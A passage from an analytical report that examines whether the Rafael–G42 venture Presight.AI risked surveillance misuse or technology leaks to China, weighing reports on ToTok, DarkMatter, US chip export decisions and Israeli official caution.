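However, the three sectors the companies named were civilian, and no joint military product of Rafael and G42 is known. The UAE also had more direct ways to obtain Israeli military technology. IAI was already working with Edge, the Emirati defence group, and MERIP reports that Elbit had opened an Emirati subsidiary by 2022 and won a $53 million contract to supply electronics for the country's air force. Because these deals were public, the Emirati government had little need to hide an arms project inside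 a company meant to serve banks and hospitals.

Rafael has since been helping to deliver Crystal Ball, a platform on which organisations from several countries share information about ransomware, according to Shephard Media's *Intelligence innovation*. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Israel and the UAE developed the platform through an international government initiative, and Shephard's account does not mention G42. This defensive project shows that Rafael could work on sensitive data with Emirati partners without Presight.AI.

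The dual-use concern is therefore well founded to the extent that Rafael had dual-use technology it could have brought to the venture, but there is no evidence that it handed any over.

### ToTok, DarkMatter and police customers

The surveillance concern is better supported, because journalists had connected G42 to an alleged spying operation before Rafael signed the agreement. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track users' conversations, locations and images. The newspaper relied on its own investigation and on US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool* (2019). The UAE had long blocked calling apps such as FaceTime and WhatsApp, while Emirati media promoted ToTok as a free way for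 foreign residents to call home.

G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder, according to BuzzFeed News' *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company*. The app's listed creator was Breej Holding, which the Times thought was most likely a front for a business affiliated with the Emirati cybersecurity firm DarkMatter. A registered shareholding is firmer evidence than an anonymous official's account, but it shows only that G42 had a stake in the app, not who saw the data or whether G42's managers knew what the government was doing with it.

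Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores. A security expert said neither company could have detected malicious intent from the app itself, which looked like an ordinary alternative to WhatsApp (Newcomb, 2019, *Why Apple and Google Have 'No Real Way' to Stop Surveillance Apps*). An inspector who examined only the software used for public safety analytics might likewise find nothing wrong, because a program that searches camera footage for a missing child can also search for a dissident.

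Peng Xiao is the other link, because he used to work at DarkMatter's subsidiary Pegasus, which has no known connection with the Israeli spyware of the same name. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) wrote in a letter that DarkMatter, which it described as a corporate affiliate of G42, had developed spyware and surveillance tools usable against dissidents, journalists and politicians. It also noted that the US State Department had fined some of DarkMatter's former American employees for breaking arms export law. The fines were an official act, but the other claims come from a committee that wanted restrictions on G42. Peng Xiao's old job does not prove that G42 does the same work, but it makes the overlap between the companies harder to dismiss.

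ToTok's makers denied that it was a spying tool. DarkMatter also responded to the allegation that it had produced the app, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Emirati messaging app ToTok revealed to be spying tool*. In November 2023, G42's CEO, Peng Xiao, said that the company had rules to protect private data but gave no details, according to Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*. He also said of AI products, "When it gets to your customers hands is where you lose control," and argued that a vendor could not be held accountable for how its customers used them.

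Technology sellers often take that position, but it is not very reassuring when the customer is a police force and the seller's chairman is the country's national security adviser. Ilan Zalayat, a researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank, raised a similar concern about the UAE as a whole in INSS's *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*. He wrote that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both AI development and the intelligence services, and that Western companies increasingly worry that the UAE could use their models and data for repression at home.

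Abu Dhabi had also bought surveillance technology from Israeli-owned companies long before the Accords. SMEX gives the example of Falcon Eye, a network of thousands of cameras on roads, in buildings and at the airport, which the emirate launched in 2016. AGT, an Israeli-owned firm, developed it with local partners after winning a contract to protect "vital facilities". Falcon Eye shows how a public safety project can become surveillance of a whole city. But the UAE could already get such systems without a joint venture, so Presight.AI would have added to an existing trade.

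Presight AI Holding now sells policing products, so public safety appears to be a real business for G42 and not just a phrase in a press statement. These sales do not show that the products contain Israeli technology, and nothing in the company's accounts suggests that they do. Anyone worried about policing software from Abu Dhabi has good reason to examine Presight, but the April 2021 agreement adds little to the case against it.

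### Chinese partners and American pressure

US officials worried mostly that technology which reached G42 might go on to China. This worry predated the agreement with Rafael. In October 2020, the Associated Press reported that the US government had warned Nevada not to use Chinese Covid-19 tests that came from the UAE.

By 2023 the main worry was G42's work with two Chinese companies under US trade restrictions, the telecoms company Huawei and the genetics company BGI. In December that year G42 said it would use hardware from American suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Peng Xiao told the Financial Times, as quoted in Fortune (2023).

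In a letter dated 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the committee's Republican chairman, asked the commerce secretary to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, which bars companies from receiving US technology without government permission. He argued that Huawei could get round US controls by using G42's computers, and that BGI could use G42's analytical capacity to exploit genetic data about Americans. He also accused Peng Xiao of running a network of companies that supported the Chinese military. He based that claim on documents that the committee had reviewed but did not reproduce, and much of the rest of the letter on press reports.

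One of the 13 names was "Presight AI". This almost certainly meant the publicly listed G42 subsidiary rather than the joint venture, because the letter does not mention Rafael, Israel or a joint venture. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the US research institute FDD, also appears to mean the subsidiary. It cites a New York Times report that American intelligence agencies were concerned about the connections of Presight AI, "one of G42's subsidiaries".

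G42 "categorically" denied the letter's claims about links to the Chinese government and military, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). It said that working with some Chinese companies was normal for an international business, and that its policy since 2022 had been to side with its US partners in advanced technology. By this account, the policy changed after G42 signed the agreement with Rafael, and G42 did not cut its ties with Huawei until December 2023. If Rafael had shared software with Presight.AI in 2021, the software would have gone to a company still doing business with Huawei.

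G42 then sold its shares in Chinese companies. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). But in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund, so some of the investments stayed in Abu Dhabi. Yoel Guzansky and Galia Lavi's *The UAE's G42 Group* (INSS, November 2024) said that G42 still had connections with BGI, Sinopharm and the internet company Tencent.

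Microsoft's investment in April 2024 was partly a reward for this withdrawal. According to FDD, the Biden administration held up the deal until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei equipment from its networks. Microsoft and G42 also signed an agreement, which they described as binding, that gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei.

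In July 2024, the Republican chairmen of two House committees asked the administration for a classified briefing on G42, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

The most serious allegation came from the Financial Times, which reported on 25 October 2025 that US intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 gave Huawei technology which China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether G42 had realised that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory" and questioned the sources' motives, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the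 key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

Later writers have repeated this report with differing confidence. FDD calls G42's involvement "unconfirmed", while INSS says the United States "discovered" the transfer. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes the technology as American, which the other accounts do not. None of them adds independent evidence, so the allegation still rests on what unnamed officials told one newspaper about intelligence that is not public.

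Although Rafael makes missiles, no published account suggests that the flight software came from Israel, and there is no public evidence that the joint venture received any technology.

The missile report did not stop US chip sales to G42 for long. In May 2025 the US and the UAE had reached a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. The first export licences that autumn included no chips for G42. On 19 November, less than four weeks after the report, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Zalayat writes that, as a condition of such sales, the UAE had to keep the new computers separate from any system that used Huawei technology. G42 said it would control the chips through a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, approved under US government guidelines.

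In January 2026 G42 (2026) publicised a joint appearance by Peng Xiao and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, whom it presented as a supporter of the partnership. The next month, G42 announced another set of safeguards for US chips as part of a State Department programme. With the looser licensing rules of July 2026, the latest US position is conditional trust, far from the blacklisting that Gallagher had asked for.

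These approvals do not prove that G42 never leaked anything. Some US defence and security officials opposed the November decision, and a former senior official told Middle East Eye that the UAE was unlikely to be loyal to the United States. The Senate Democrats also point to a possible conflict of interest. Entities associated with Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before President Trump took office, and Peng Xiao joined its board. The Democrats say the UAE may have paid for favourable treatment, but they do not show that the investment caused the chip approvals.

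The safeguards would not have helped Rafael much in any case, because they cover chips, which inspectors can find and count in a data centre. Rafael would probably have contributed software and know-how, which an engineer can copy or remember. To protect these, the Israeli government would have had to set its own conditions.

### Whether Israel shared the worry

*Relations between China and the Gulf States*, a paper by the Israeli researchers Guzansky and Lavi, raised the same problem in June 2021, two months after the signing. Published by INSS, it warned that Israeli technology exported to the Gulf could leak to China and from there to Israel's enemies, "above all Iran". It called for the government to examine joint technology projects with Gulf states and strengthen its supervision of investment. The paper did not name Rafael or G42, although their agreement closely fitted its argument.

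In November 2024 they wrote that possible leaks "should also concern Israel" because Israeli companies had signed several agreements with G42. They mentioned Rafael's 2020 Covid-19 memorandum but not Presight.AI, and again asked for a mechanism to assess each joint project. But they described Israel's ventures with G42 as "very limited and largely theoretical at this stage", and thought that only the partnership with Viola had continued. If they were right, there was little or nothing to leak through a venture with Rafael by then.

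INSS is a think tank, and no Israeli official is known to have said publicly that G42 might pass Israeli technology to China. Officials had doubts about giving sensitive technology to the UAE, but for other reasons. JNS's *Secret drone deal caused tension between Israel, United Arab Emirates* reports that the defence ministry's reservations helped stop a private Israeli company's sale of drones to the Emiratis in 2009. In December 2021, eight months after Rafael and G42 signed, *UAE pressuring Israel to approve Iron Dome sale* (Tuchfeld, 2021) quoted officials as saying that Israel could not risk stationing sensitive defence systems in a country with full diplomatic and trade ties to Iran. Such caution might have slowed approval of Presight.AI, but no source connects the two.

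Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Israel sent the UAE one of Rafael's Iron Dome systems and Israeli troops to operate it, according to Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026). Because its own troops operated the system, Israel could help defend the UAE without handing over the technology. To build products with G42, however, Rafael would almost certainly have had to share some of its own technology.
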